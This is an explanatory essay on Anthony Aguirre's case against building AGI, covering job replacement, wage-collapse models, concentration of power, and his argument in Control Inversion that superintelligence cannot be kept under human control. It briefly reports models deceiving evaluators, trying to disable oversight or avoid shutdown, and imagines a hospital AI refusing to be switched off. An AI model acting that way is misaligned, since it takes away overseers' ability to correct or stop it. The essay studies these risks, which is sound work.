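# Anthony Aguirre on AGI, the Concentration of Power and the Replacement of Humans

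## Who is Anthony Aguirre and what does he argue?

Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that humanity should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several of the world's largest companies are trying to build. By AGI he means, roughly, AI that could do all the intellectual work of top human experts without supervision.

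Aguirre expects AGI to replace workers, concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and leave most people with little say over their future, even without a disaster. He also shares the common worry that AGI could cause human extinction or turn on its makers, but a large part of his case doesn't depend on it.

### Career and main texts

Aguirre came to AI from physics. He took his doctorate at Harvard and did postdoctoral work at the Institute for Advanced Study, according to the OECD's profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, and he holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He has studied black holes, the foundations of quantum and statistical mechanics, and inflationary cosmology, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. According to *Anthony Aguirre*, a biography from the Colorado technology-policy centre Silicon Flatirons, he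 co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, in 2006. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Metaculus, a website where people forecast developments in science and technology.

Anthony Aguirre is president and CEO of the Future of Life Institute, according to its staff page, *Our people*, though older biographies list him as executive director. Scripps News also called him CEO in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (September 2026), which reported his warning that unchecked AI development could end with machines running civilization.

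Aguirre published his first long statement on the subject, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, on 17 November 2023, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, he argued that people can and should decline to build AI that outperforms nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. He called the line nobody should cross "the Gate". He estimated that training a model like GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and suggested that this number might mark the border between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them.

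In March 2025 he rewrote the 2023 essay as *Keep the Future Human*, with the same central demand. The new version has a chapter on why companies and countries race towards AGI, a section on the concentration of power, and a long description of what he wants people to build instead.

The rewrite also proposes a higher limit, a legal ceiling on training that starts at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the 2023 figure. The two limits serve somewhat different purposes, since the later one is mainly a backstop against AI far beyond human ability. But models that used up to ten times GPT-4's computation had arrived between the two versions, and Aguirre wrote that society had absorbed AI of this level fairly smoothly, with most users treating it as a clever but limited temporary worker. His 2023 limit was a guess about where serious trouble starts, and AI went some way past it without the loss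 of control he fears.

*Control Inversion* followed on 13 November 2025, with the narrower aim of showing that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. Its central claim is that increasingly autonomous AI will take power away from its owners, whereas a tool would give them more. The abstract of *Control Inversion* (2025) disclaims any policy recommendation, so a reader can accept the paper's diagnosis and still reject the essay's remedy. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the AI companies in the race, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025) that he thought the arguments were getting harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others had predicted for years were turning up in deployed systems. His is an informed opinion about the claim's plausibility, but nobody can yet test the claim about superintelligence itself.

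Aguirre has since written an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. According to the notes to an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, it is about four races: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, for automation and for superintelligence. The institute released another conversation with him, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, on 2 December 2026.

*Keep the Future Human* ends with a disclaimer that the opinions in it are Aguirre's, and that they are compatible with the Future of Life Institute's official position but not a statement of it. His views and the institute's position are close. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who both sit on the institute's board, commented on the manuscript, and the web edition directs corrections to an institute address. Still, the detailed proposals are Aguirre's, and the institute does not necessarily endorse each of them.

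### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre admits that "AGI" is hard to define. He notes that leaked documents reportedly showed OpenAI and Microsoft defining it by contract as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. The usual phrase "human-level AI" is also imprecise. People's abilities differ enormously, so there is no single human level, and a machine may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another.

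His solution is to read the letters differently, as Autonomous General Intelligence. An appendix to the essay says what it takes for a system to be strong in each property:

- Autonomy: it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. A system also qualifies if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality: it has a wide scope, handles tasks for which its developers never trained it, and can learn new ones.
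- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to manage this across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre sorts some familiar systems by these tests. In the table, a dash means that he gives no verdict.

| System | What it does | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Language model | No | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Drives | Yes | No | – |
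| AlphaFold | Predicts the shapes of proteins | – | No | Yes |
| MuZero | Learns to play many games | – | Yes | Yes |

The difference is easy to see in a hospital, one of the settings Aguirre uses. GPT-4 has only one of the three properties, generality. It can summarise a paper or draft a letter to a patient, but a doctor has to check the result and decide what happens next. A system that is general and expert but passive, which Aguirre calls an oracle, might name the right diagnosis and propose a good treatment, but somebody must still think to ask, order the tests and act on the answer. A system with all three properties could read all the incoming patient data, design treatments, run the clinical trials and schedule the staff for several hospitals at once, without needing a person to fill any gaps. This is why Aguirre thinks that only a system with all three can replace people one for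 one, while lesser systems make them more productive or take over parts of their work.

The claim is strongest for jobs that mix many kinds of task and weaker for narrow ones. A self-driving car, for example, has almost no generality but can still put a taxi driver out of work. Aguirre partly concedes this. He expects AI to replace far fewer jobs outright if the Gates are closed, but he still thinks large labour displacement is probable over a period of years.

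When Aguirre wrote, AI most conspicuously lacked autonomy. He explains that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step task only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). To succeed 19 times in 20, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. People do such tasks routinely, but the assistants of early 2025 mostly could not, which is largely why their developers had not let them take complex actions.

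He did not expect the gap to last. For each ability that AI lacked, he estimated how AI would reach human level. For agency, meaning action in pursuit of goals, he put 90% on combining existing models with techniques researchers already knew, 5% on making the models bigger and 5% on new methods. In the essay's table of AI types, the row for full AGI reads "No current examples - theoretical". That entry describes AI as of March 2025, so it doesn't show how close the agents of 2026 come to full AGI.

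Aguirre's definition of AGI contains two different standards. He says that full AGI performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and that no individual human can do this, only a large group of experts together. But he also describes the overlap of the three properties as something that humans, and so far only humans, possess. The overlap is the lower standard, so a machine could plausibly meet it, and start to replace people, well before it qualified as full AGI.

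### Tools on one side, superintelligence on the other

Aguirre would instead build what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three properties or because its makers can guarantee limits on it. He does not claim that these tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger. They range from narrow systems with superhuman skill to general assistants of roughly human ability. Tool AI can also combine several components, provided that people can follow and check how the parts work together.

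The line between tools and AGI is less firm than the three-part scheme suggests. Aguirre acknowledges in a note that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. His test for autonomy includes systems that someone *could* easily make autonomous. By that standard, an oracle that needs only a little extra software to act on its answers already has all three properties. How much of today's AI counts as a tool therefore depends on how hard it is to turn into an agent, which is an engineering question the definition can't settle.

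Aguirre defines superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, as AI that far surpasses human abilities in every domain, including what people achieve by working together. He asks the reader to picture, as a bare minimum, a large number of AGIs, each better than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. He thinks dealing with it would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilization than talking to another mind.

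### The argument in five steps

The steps of Aguirre's argument are spread over several chapters of the essay. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Companies race to replace labour. AGI could take over whole jobs, and pay for human work is a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so even a fraction of it would be an enormous prize. This step needs neither a catastrophe nor a hostile AI. It needs a product that works and firms that want to sell it.
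2. Power gathers in few hands. A small number of companies, or the governments that take hold of their systems, could end up with more economic and political power than nation states have now. No hostile AI is necessary here either. An obedient one would serve the purpose better.
3. People delegate decisions. A chief executive whose competitors let AI decide quickly and well cannot afford to deliberate at human speed, and a military commander is in the same position. The machine can be entirely benign. Its advice is good, which is why people keep taking it.
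4. Control passes to AI. This can happen in two ways, and only one of them involves hostility. People may go on delegating until their own part is to click "yes", or AI systems may take power because power helps with almost any goal. Aguirre expects a mixture. He also expects AGI to help design its own successors and so lead on to superintelligence, which he thinks no human institution could control.
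5. Governments should therefore stop AGI and favour tools. Aguirre calls this closing the Gates. It is a recommendation, and it needs two further premises: that tools can deliver most of what people want from AI, and that states can enforce the limits.

Aguirre also argues that the race makes a large war more likely, because a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival that seemed about to win the race. None of the five steps depends on such a war.

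Steps 2 and 4 are in tension, because companies or governments hold the power if they keep control of AGI, and the AI holds it if they don't. Aguirre answers that most of humanity loses out in either case, or in a mixture of the two, so he does not have to say which will happen. This makes the argument hard to refute by disputing a single prediction. The case for stopping AGI altogether, however, depends much more on the loss of control than on the first two steps. Somebody who accepts those two but doubts the fourth has a reason to worry about monopoly and inequality, and might reasonably prefer taxes or public ownership to a ban.

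Even the good outcome doesn't satisfy Aguirre. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he distinguished being safe from being in control, and gave parents as an example of something that is aligned with you and keeps you safe. A small child with loving parents is well looked after but decides very little. The essay uses the same comparison for the best case after AGI, in which machines think, plan and create on people's behalf: "We would be spoiled, but spoiled children." He writes that humanity may one day decide that machines would run the world better, but that it should do so with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a discussion that includes the whole world, not because a few technology companies were in a race.

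## Why does he expect AGI to replace workers rather than assist them?

Aguirre's reason is commercial. A company with general-purpose AI can sell to every industry at once, and every industry pays for people's time. Aguirre writes that AI companies believe nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a tool that makes an employee more productive, but that a business will pay that much for a system that does the employee's job. If half of the $100 trillion world economy went to pay, and AI companies collected 5% of that half, they would take in $2.5 trillion a year. The two percentages are illustrative, but Aguirre also puts the potential gain in the trillions.

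The price difference between a tool and a replacement is probably smaller than he suggests. If a firm has enough work for two accountants, a tool that lets one of them do it all is worth about one accountant's salary. The other accountant loses their job, but the firm still needs the first to check the results and handle whatever the software cannot. Aguirre acknowledges this and uses the word "replace" only for AGI.

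Aguirre thinks a company could replace you with AGI, and would probably save money, if you can do your job from behind a computer, with little in-person contact outside your organisation and no legal responsibility to outsiders. He expects much physical work to be automated too once AGI starts designing robots.

### Do companies want to replace workers?

Aguirre's first piece of evidence is OpenAI's public definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This shows that OpenAI is aiming at machines that could do most jobs without supervision, but not that the machines would be cheaper than people or that its customers would use them to cut staff.

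The second is a call for new companies from Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds start-ups. According to the passage Aguirre quotes, earlier business software made workers slightly more efficient, whereas the selling point of the new AI agents is "to automate the work entirely". Y Combinator thought the opportunity might produce another 100 companies worth $1 billion each. This is very strong evidence of what investors want. But the passage is about "vertical" agents, which specialise in one industry or function. If they can automate the work entirely, then replacing workers doesn't require AGI, and Aguirre is wrong to treat AGI as the line between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them.

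He also says that AI companies and investors talk quite freely in private about replacing workers. He is well placed to know, but he names nobody, and readers can't check the claim.

More of this talk has since become public. Jassem (2026) reported in September, in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, that Anthropic had outlined three levels of AI disruption to the US job market. The headline figure was the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years. Other technology leaders have begun to suggest ways to reduce the harm to workers. Wilkins (2026) noted in a hostile article, *AI Billionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, that Elon Musk had floated a "universal high income" and that Amazon's Jeff Bezos wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax.

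These statements are better evidence that the companies expect to displace workers than that they intend to. But Aguirre's argument holds even without that intention, as long as customers would rather pay for a machine than for a person, and competition usually pushes them toward that choice.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

Aguirre relies on the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators for the effect on pay. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat all work as a huge number of tiny tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as computing improves, and only people can do the rest. Producing anything takes a mixture of tasks, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

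Automation then pushes wages both up and down. When machines do the easy tasks, the hard ones become the bottleneck, and people who can do them are worth more. But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay. The upward push is stronger early on, but the downward push later overtakes it.

A made-up job shows the mechanism.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour handling insurance claims. Each claim takes ten one-hour tasks, so it costs $300. A machine can do a one-hour task for $1.

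- Nine tasks automated: the machine's share of a claim costs $9 and the clerk works one hour on it. The clerk can now finish ten claims in the time that one used to take. An employer could pay up to $291 for that hour before the old method became cheaper. Whether the clerk gets anything like this depends on demand. If customers want ten times as many claims handled, every clerk keeps a job and pay can rise a lot. If they want the same number as before, nine clerks in ten have nothing to do, and competition between them pulls pay down.
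- All ten automated: the machine will do the last hour for $1 too. No employer has a reason to pay a clerk more than $1 for it, however skilled the clerk is.

The cap depends on the machine's price as well as its ability. If the machine cost $50 an hour to run, the clerk would still be cheaper at $30.

Korinek and Suh work out the same pattern for a whole economy. In one of their examples, there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. As long as labour stays scarce, the wage is (Y × (1 − Φ))<sup>5</sup>, where Y is total output and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The example gives the following figures, with output and the wage both set at 1 before any automation.

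| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level and then drops by about 85%, while output never falls. The drop ends once machines can do 91% of tasks. From then on, an hour of human work costs the same as an hour of equivalent machine work.

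The threshold depends on how much machinery there is. With a hundred units of machinery per unit of labour instead of ten, it rises to 99%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it. If automation is gradual and some tasks always stay out of reach, output and wages both keep growing, at about 2% a year according to Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, growth is about ten times faster, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the fourth scenario, much of the economy is automated quickly and then automation slows. Wages collapse but recover once investment catches up.

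Aguirre concludes in a note that closing the Gates is useful because "we get the productivity without the vanished human wages". This is true in the model if doing so keeps the economy on the left side of the hump. The burst scenario fits his conclusion poorly, because wages collapse in it even though machines never learn to do everything.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. RAISE US is a new organisation that helps workers retrain, and its backers include AI and technology companies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's launch announcement (2026). The report's main finding is that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its earlier trend had continued.

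Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall from the trend to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

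Extending a past trend can't show what caused the change. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which trend is extended. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, used a trend from 2015 to 2019 and a somewhat different set of industries, and found a gap twice as large by February 2026.

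He doubts that pandemic hiring explains much of the slump. The information sector, the closest to tech, accounts for less than a tenth of his gap, and the gap has been widening, whereas a temporary correction should have narrowed it. That argument is reasonable, but employment in these industries peaked around late 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT and few firms could have reorganised around it. AI may well have deepened the slump, but it's hard to see how AI could have started it.

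Studies that compare more and less exposed workers come closer to isolating AI's effect. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to sort 321 occupations by exposure. After 2023, real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations dropped by 6.7% relative to the others, but they found no detectable effect on employment. Low earners fared worst, while top earners showed no significant loss. The two economists, who work for the investment firm Apollo, think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding pay down rather than by cutting staff.

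The study that finds fewer jobs for exposed workers and the one that does not could both be right, since a fall among new graduates might barely change an occupation's total employment. Others doubt that AI is the main cause even for the young. The consultancy McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which sees no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole.

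I think that AI is probably making it harder for some people to start an office career, and that nobody has yet shown mass replacement of workers. Neither finding directly tests Aguirre's prediction, because his prediction is about AGI.

### What might protect workers?

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour of legal work is worth more to her than an hour of typing. Similarly, even if machines became better than people at everything, people would have work as long as there were too few machines to do it all.

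This argument is good on jobs but much weaker on pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, everybody still works after the collapse, some of them on tasks that machines can also do, and their pay equals the cost of using a machine instead. The claims clerk could find work at $1 an hour, but whether the clerk could live on that depends on prices. If all prices fell by the same proportion as the cost of an insurance claim, which went from $300 to $10, then $1 would buy what $30 used to. But housing and food require land and energy, which don't become abundant just because thinking does. Korinek and Suh find that such scarce inputs worsen the outlook for wages. They also find that automating research could raise the return on everything, including human work, so the wage floor need not stay low.

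Another objection is that some tasks may resist automation indefinitely. If enough of them do, wages can rise forever in the model. Korinek and Suh doubt that tasks can resist automation forever, because the human brain has finite computing power, which limits how difficult a task people can do. They apply similar reasoning to the hope that new technology will create new kinds of work. For example, writing instructions for AI is a new job, but it consists of old tasks such as deciding what you want, reading the output and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all of those tasks can do the new job.

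For now, AI does create work. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported LinkedIn data showing 1.3 million new roles such as AI engineer and data annotator, and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven workers could do so with little or no retraining. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a 2025 International Labour Organization study which found that generative AI was more likely to change jobs than to replace them.

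These forecasts are plausible for AI that leaves some work for people. Aguirre worries that retraining wouldn't help workers replaced by AGI, because AGI would already have learned the next job too. If he is right, the number of jobs that today's AI creates is weak evidence about AGI's effect on employment.

People may also prefer to have humans do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps human by choice, such as that of priests and judges, and they show that enough of it would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. These jobs would need to absorb most of today's office workers. Care and teaching could probably employ more of them than the priesthood could.

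### Would tools be much better for workers?

Aguirre expects Tool AI to displace many workers too. He also expects it to increase inequality, and he isn't sure that cheaper goods would compensate the people who lose out. He therefore wants some form of basic income or assets in a world with Tool AI as well.

A worker who loses a job to a tool is at first no better off than one who loses it to an AGI. But with tools, there should still be work that only people can do, and employers who have to compete to hire them. This advantage depends on how much of that work is left, which Aguirre's three properties don't measure. A thousand narrow tools, none of them close to being an AGI, could together cover 90% of the tasks in an economy, and in the example above that is enough to wipe out most of the gain in wages.

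Korinek and Suh offer him some support. They find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably when AGI is on the way, although society would give up a growing share of output. But in their model, the slowdown works by limiting how many tasks machines take over and how fast. A ban on AGI would limit automation only indirectly, and might not limit it at all if companies responded by investing heavily in specialised agents of the kind Y Combinator asked for.

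## Who would gain power from AGI, and how could people lose control without a catastrophe?

Aguirre thinks power could end up with AI companies, governments, or the AI systems themselves. The companies would gain it first because they are building AGI and would own it. He expects a handful of giant firms to absorb much of the economy. Governments might then take over the firms, or the firms might in effect take over governments.

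AI companies already train their systems to refuse some requests, such as help building a bomb. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the seventh chapter of his essay, Aguirre grants that these safeguards may hinder criminals but says they do nothing about concentrated power. Suppose an insurer replaces 5,000 clerks with AI. The insurer has broken no rule, the AI company gets paid, and money that used to go to 5,000 households now goes to two firms. If thousands of employers do the same, a few AI suppliers end up with a large share of the economy's income without any safeguard failing. Aguirre also thinks governments will surely get access to powerful AI for military use and surveillance, whatever it refuses to do for the public.

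Aguirre suggests asking three questions about any risk from AGI. Would AGI allow it in a way, or on a scale, that would otherwise be impossible? Would anybody benefit from it? Would existing institutions effectively prevent it? There is trouble if the first two answers are yes and the third is no.

For power concentration, the answer to the first question is probably yes. Powerful people have always needed many others to cooperate. Employees can resign or talk to the press, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An owner of obedient AGI would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The answer to the second question is plainly yes, given what companies hope to earn.

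The third is harder, because competition law, taxes, courts and elections all exist to limit private or public power. Aguirre replies that AI companies fight regulation, and that much of it wouldn't address the problem anyway. A law can require AI to be safe without stopping a firm from replacing its whole staff or letting AI run the business. But he accepts that society might adapt if it had much more time, so his "no" is mostly a claim about speed. The test is useful for spotting a danger but poor for estimating how likely it is, partly because it leaves out the rival firms, foreign governments, voters and others who would lose from one firm's dominance and would fight it.

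### From lost wages to lost influence

People who lost their jobs to AGI would still have a vote, but they would lose the influence that comes from being needed, which is much of the influence ordinary people have. Workers can now strike, and governments have a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content because they need people to pay taxes and staff the army. A rich person who wants something done today has to find capable people and persuade them to help. With AGI, they could buy the result directly, so those who already had capital would gain the most.

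Suppose, using invented figures, that a government raises $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on profits. After AGI arrives, wages bring in $10 billion and profits $190 billion. The government is twice as rich, but 95% of its money now comes from companies. Even with no change to the constitution, a general strike would now hardly affect the government's budget, while it would have much to fear if the AI companies threatened to move abroad.

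AI safety researchers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. They argue that small improvements in AI would be enough to cause it, without any coordinated grab for power by machines. AI would become more competitive than people in one role after another, including worker, decision-maker, artist and companion. The economy and the state have served people fairly well partly because neither could run without them.

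Aguirre agrees that competition drives the process and that nobody has to intend the result. He also worries about culture, which he thinks could effectively end as a human activity once AI creates or selects most of what people read, watch and hear. But in the gradual account, people could lose control without AGI or superintelligence, whereas Aguirre thinks the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence makes the loss so hard to avoid. He also expects AI to seize some power as well as receive it. If the gradual account is right, a large collection of narrow tools could also erode people's influence, and closing the Gates might only slow this down.

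Retired people are a reasonable counterexample to both accounts. Most do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own savings. People can therefore keep their influence after they stop working, at least where they have assets and elections are fair. But retired people live in countries that still need everyone else's work. It is much less certain that elections would stay fair in a country that needed hardly anyone's work.

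### How does delegation turn into loss of control?

The companies and governments that gained power from AGI might not keep it. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive who gets an AGI because her competitors have one. She can see that it has done what she wanted but understands very little of how. Before long it is also advising her on what to want, and each time she overrules it, she risks falling behind competitors who defer to theirs.

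A person overseeing an AI can keep her authority over its decisions but lack the time to review them properly. If the AI brings her 20 decisions in an eight-hour day, she can spend 24 minutes on each. If it brings her 2,000, she has about 14 seconds. She can still reject any of them, but she rarely has time to find a reason to, so her approval becomes a formality.

Aguirre thinks that people will eventually be no more able to turn such systems off than they can turn off oil companies, the internet or capitalism. The off switch might still work, but using it would be ruinous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes how an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards.

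Aguirre sees early signs in students who use AI because their classmates do, and in artists and programmers who fear that others will undercut them. He admits that these cases feel like delegating under pressure rather than losing control. They are better evidence for his claim that competition makes people use AI than for his claim that they then can't stop.

### The argument of *Control Inversion*

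In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can do five things:

- understand what it is doing and why
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency.

None of these is the same as alignment, because an AI can be aligned, in a sense, without being under control. For example, an AI that ran a hospital and cared deeply about the patients might refuse to let anyone switch it off, because patients would die.

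Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not meet these conditions with a superintelligence. One is that control is adversarial, because a system is more likely to achieve any goal if nobody shuts it down or changes the goal, and if it has more money and power. He compares this to companies, which pursue profit and so come to seek political influence and secrecy. People trying to control a superintelligence would therefore be competing with something faster and better at strategy. In tests, existing models have sometimes deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight or avoid shutdown.

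Another argument is that control would fail even with perfect alignment, because people and AGI differ too much in speed and complexity. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. One of her eight-hour days is 400 company hours, or ten working weeks. If she takes an hour to think about a proposal, her staff wait 50 hours. When she goes home for 16 hours, they work another 800 before she returns.

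Nobody in this company has to be disloyal. In Clark's retelling, the staff find well-meaning ways to work around her because the company can't function while it waits for someone so slow and so often away. Clark called this "quite persuasive". Speed is only part of the problem, since her employees are at least human. The essay compares humans overseeing superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even with a bylaw to "do what the fern wants", it isn't clear what obeying it would involve.

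Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from control theory. In its simplest form, if D things can go wrong and a controller has R responses, the controller can at best narrow the possible outcomes to D/R. A controller with ten responses to 100 problems still leaves at least ten possible outcomes. Aguirre puts it roughly as a controller needing as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom.

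That version is too strong, because the law limits control over the outcomes you care about, not over everything the system does. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it controls the temperature of a room whose air contains an astronomical number of moving molecules. Ashby's law would therefore not stop people from controlling a superintelligence if what they wanted from it were as simple and measurable as a temperature. It is a more serious obstacle if they want it to run an economy in a way they would approve of.

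Aguirre's remaining argument is that even if methods of control existed, companies in a race would have little time to use them, customers would want to delegate more, and autonomous systems might copy themselves beyond anyone's reach. He allows that people might in theory build a controllable superintelligence by increasing its abilities gradually and proving mathematically that each version was safe, but he thinks this would need a near-complete reversal of how companies work now. In the essay he writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and he explains in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

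### Must an owner follow every step?

People often keep control of things they don't understand. A patient under anaesthetic can't follow an operation, but she chose to have it, and other surgeons can judge whether it went well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that control doesn't require a person to approve every action. An owner can restrict a system's permissions, monitor it with other software, and rehearse what to do if something goes wrong. For this to work, people need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop it.

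*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about who has the power to stop frontier AI developers, separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means it is possible to stop the system. Institutional control also requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The slow chief executive could have an off switch that always works and still lack institutional control.

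She could regain some control, however, by ordering that nobody open a factory or spend more than $1 million without her approval. Loyal staff would obey, and the company would sit idle for 50 hours for each hour she spent deciding. She would have real control over the biggest decisions, so the difference in speed doesn't make control impossible by itself. But the delays would set her company back a great deal, and whether she could accept them would depend on whether her rivals put up with the same delays.

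Perfectly aligned staff would help too, because they would work around her only where she would want them to. But they would still need to know what she wants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions. You can see why by taking the title literally. An ant might want you to leave out more sugar, but it has no opinion about most of your choices, including many that affect it.

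AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre responds with his fern analogy again. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up through a college graduate and a manager to the head of General Motors. He says the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its bosses happen to care about ferns. The analogy illustrates how the plan could fail, but it assumes that the instructions lose influence on the way up, which the companies hope to prevent by checking each step.

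An owner of AGI can therefore probably keep control without following every step, as long as the AI isn't too far beyond human ability. Aguirre partly agrees. He accepts that there is a case that roughly human-level AGI would be manageable, since the world is already full of clever people who are more or less manageable. He also says that people could stop AGI from developing into superintelligence, especially if few parties had it and they felt no pressure to race. But under those conditions, a small group would also hold the most power over everyone else.

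### Why does he think no human group can win the race?

Aguirre lists four ways in which the race to AGI could end:

1. Somebody stops it, by agreement or by force.
2. One side builds powerful AGI and stops the others.
3. The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
4. Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre sees little chance of a peaceful stop while each side believes the other would rush ahead. The only way out he sees is for everybody to realise that winning is impossible. He thinks something like this happened late in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered nuclear attack disastrous for the attacker.

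To keep its lead, the first side to get AGI would have to stop everyone else from getting it, and the others would see this coming. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose all its power would try to steal the technology or destroy it. It might start by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and Aguirre thinks the conflict would probably end in a catastrophic war. If several sides reach superintelligence together, either the AI systems escape their control or hostile governments and companies each command an extremely powerful weapon, which also seems likely to lead to war.

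The argument is a strong case against planning to win quickly and live safely afterwards, but it is weaker as a proof that nobody could do so. A government might not realise how far ahead its rival is until too late, or might accept a share of the benefits rather than start a nuclear war. Aguirre says that the first party to have AGI could, in principle, gain unstoppable power. His conclusion that AI wins whenever war doesn't break out also depends on the claim that nobody can control superintelligence. If that claim is wrong, avoiding war could leave one company or government in charge of the world, the outcome that people worried about concentrated power fear most.

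### Should people hand over control on purpose?

So far, people have lost control through competition or because they couldn't prevent it. In November 2026 a public argument began over whether they should give it up deliberately, an idea critics call "handoverism". Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that many of them think it should.

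Supporters of giving AI control often start from self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that once AI is better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and safety statistics can't show that the car should make that choice.

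In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an AI developer who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo also discusses the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. She doubts that anybody could establish this. She asks what democracy would mean after most of humanity had agreed to the change, and how people would remain useful to one another.

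Much of the argument was about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Mills, Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported human control that month.

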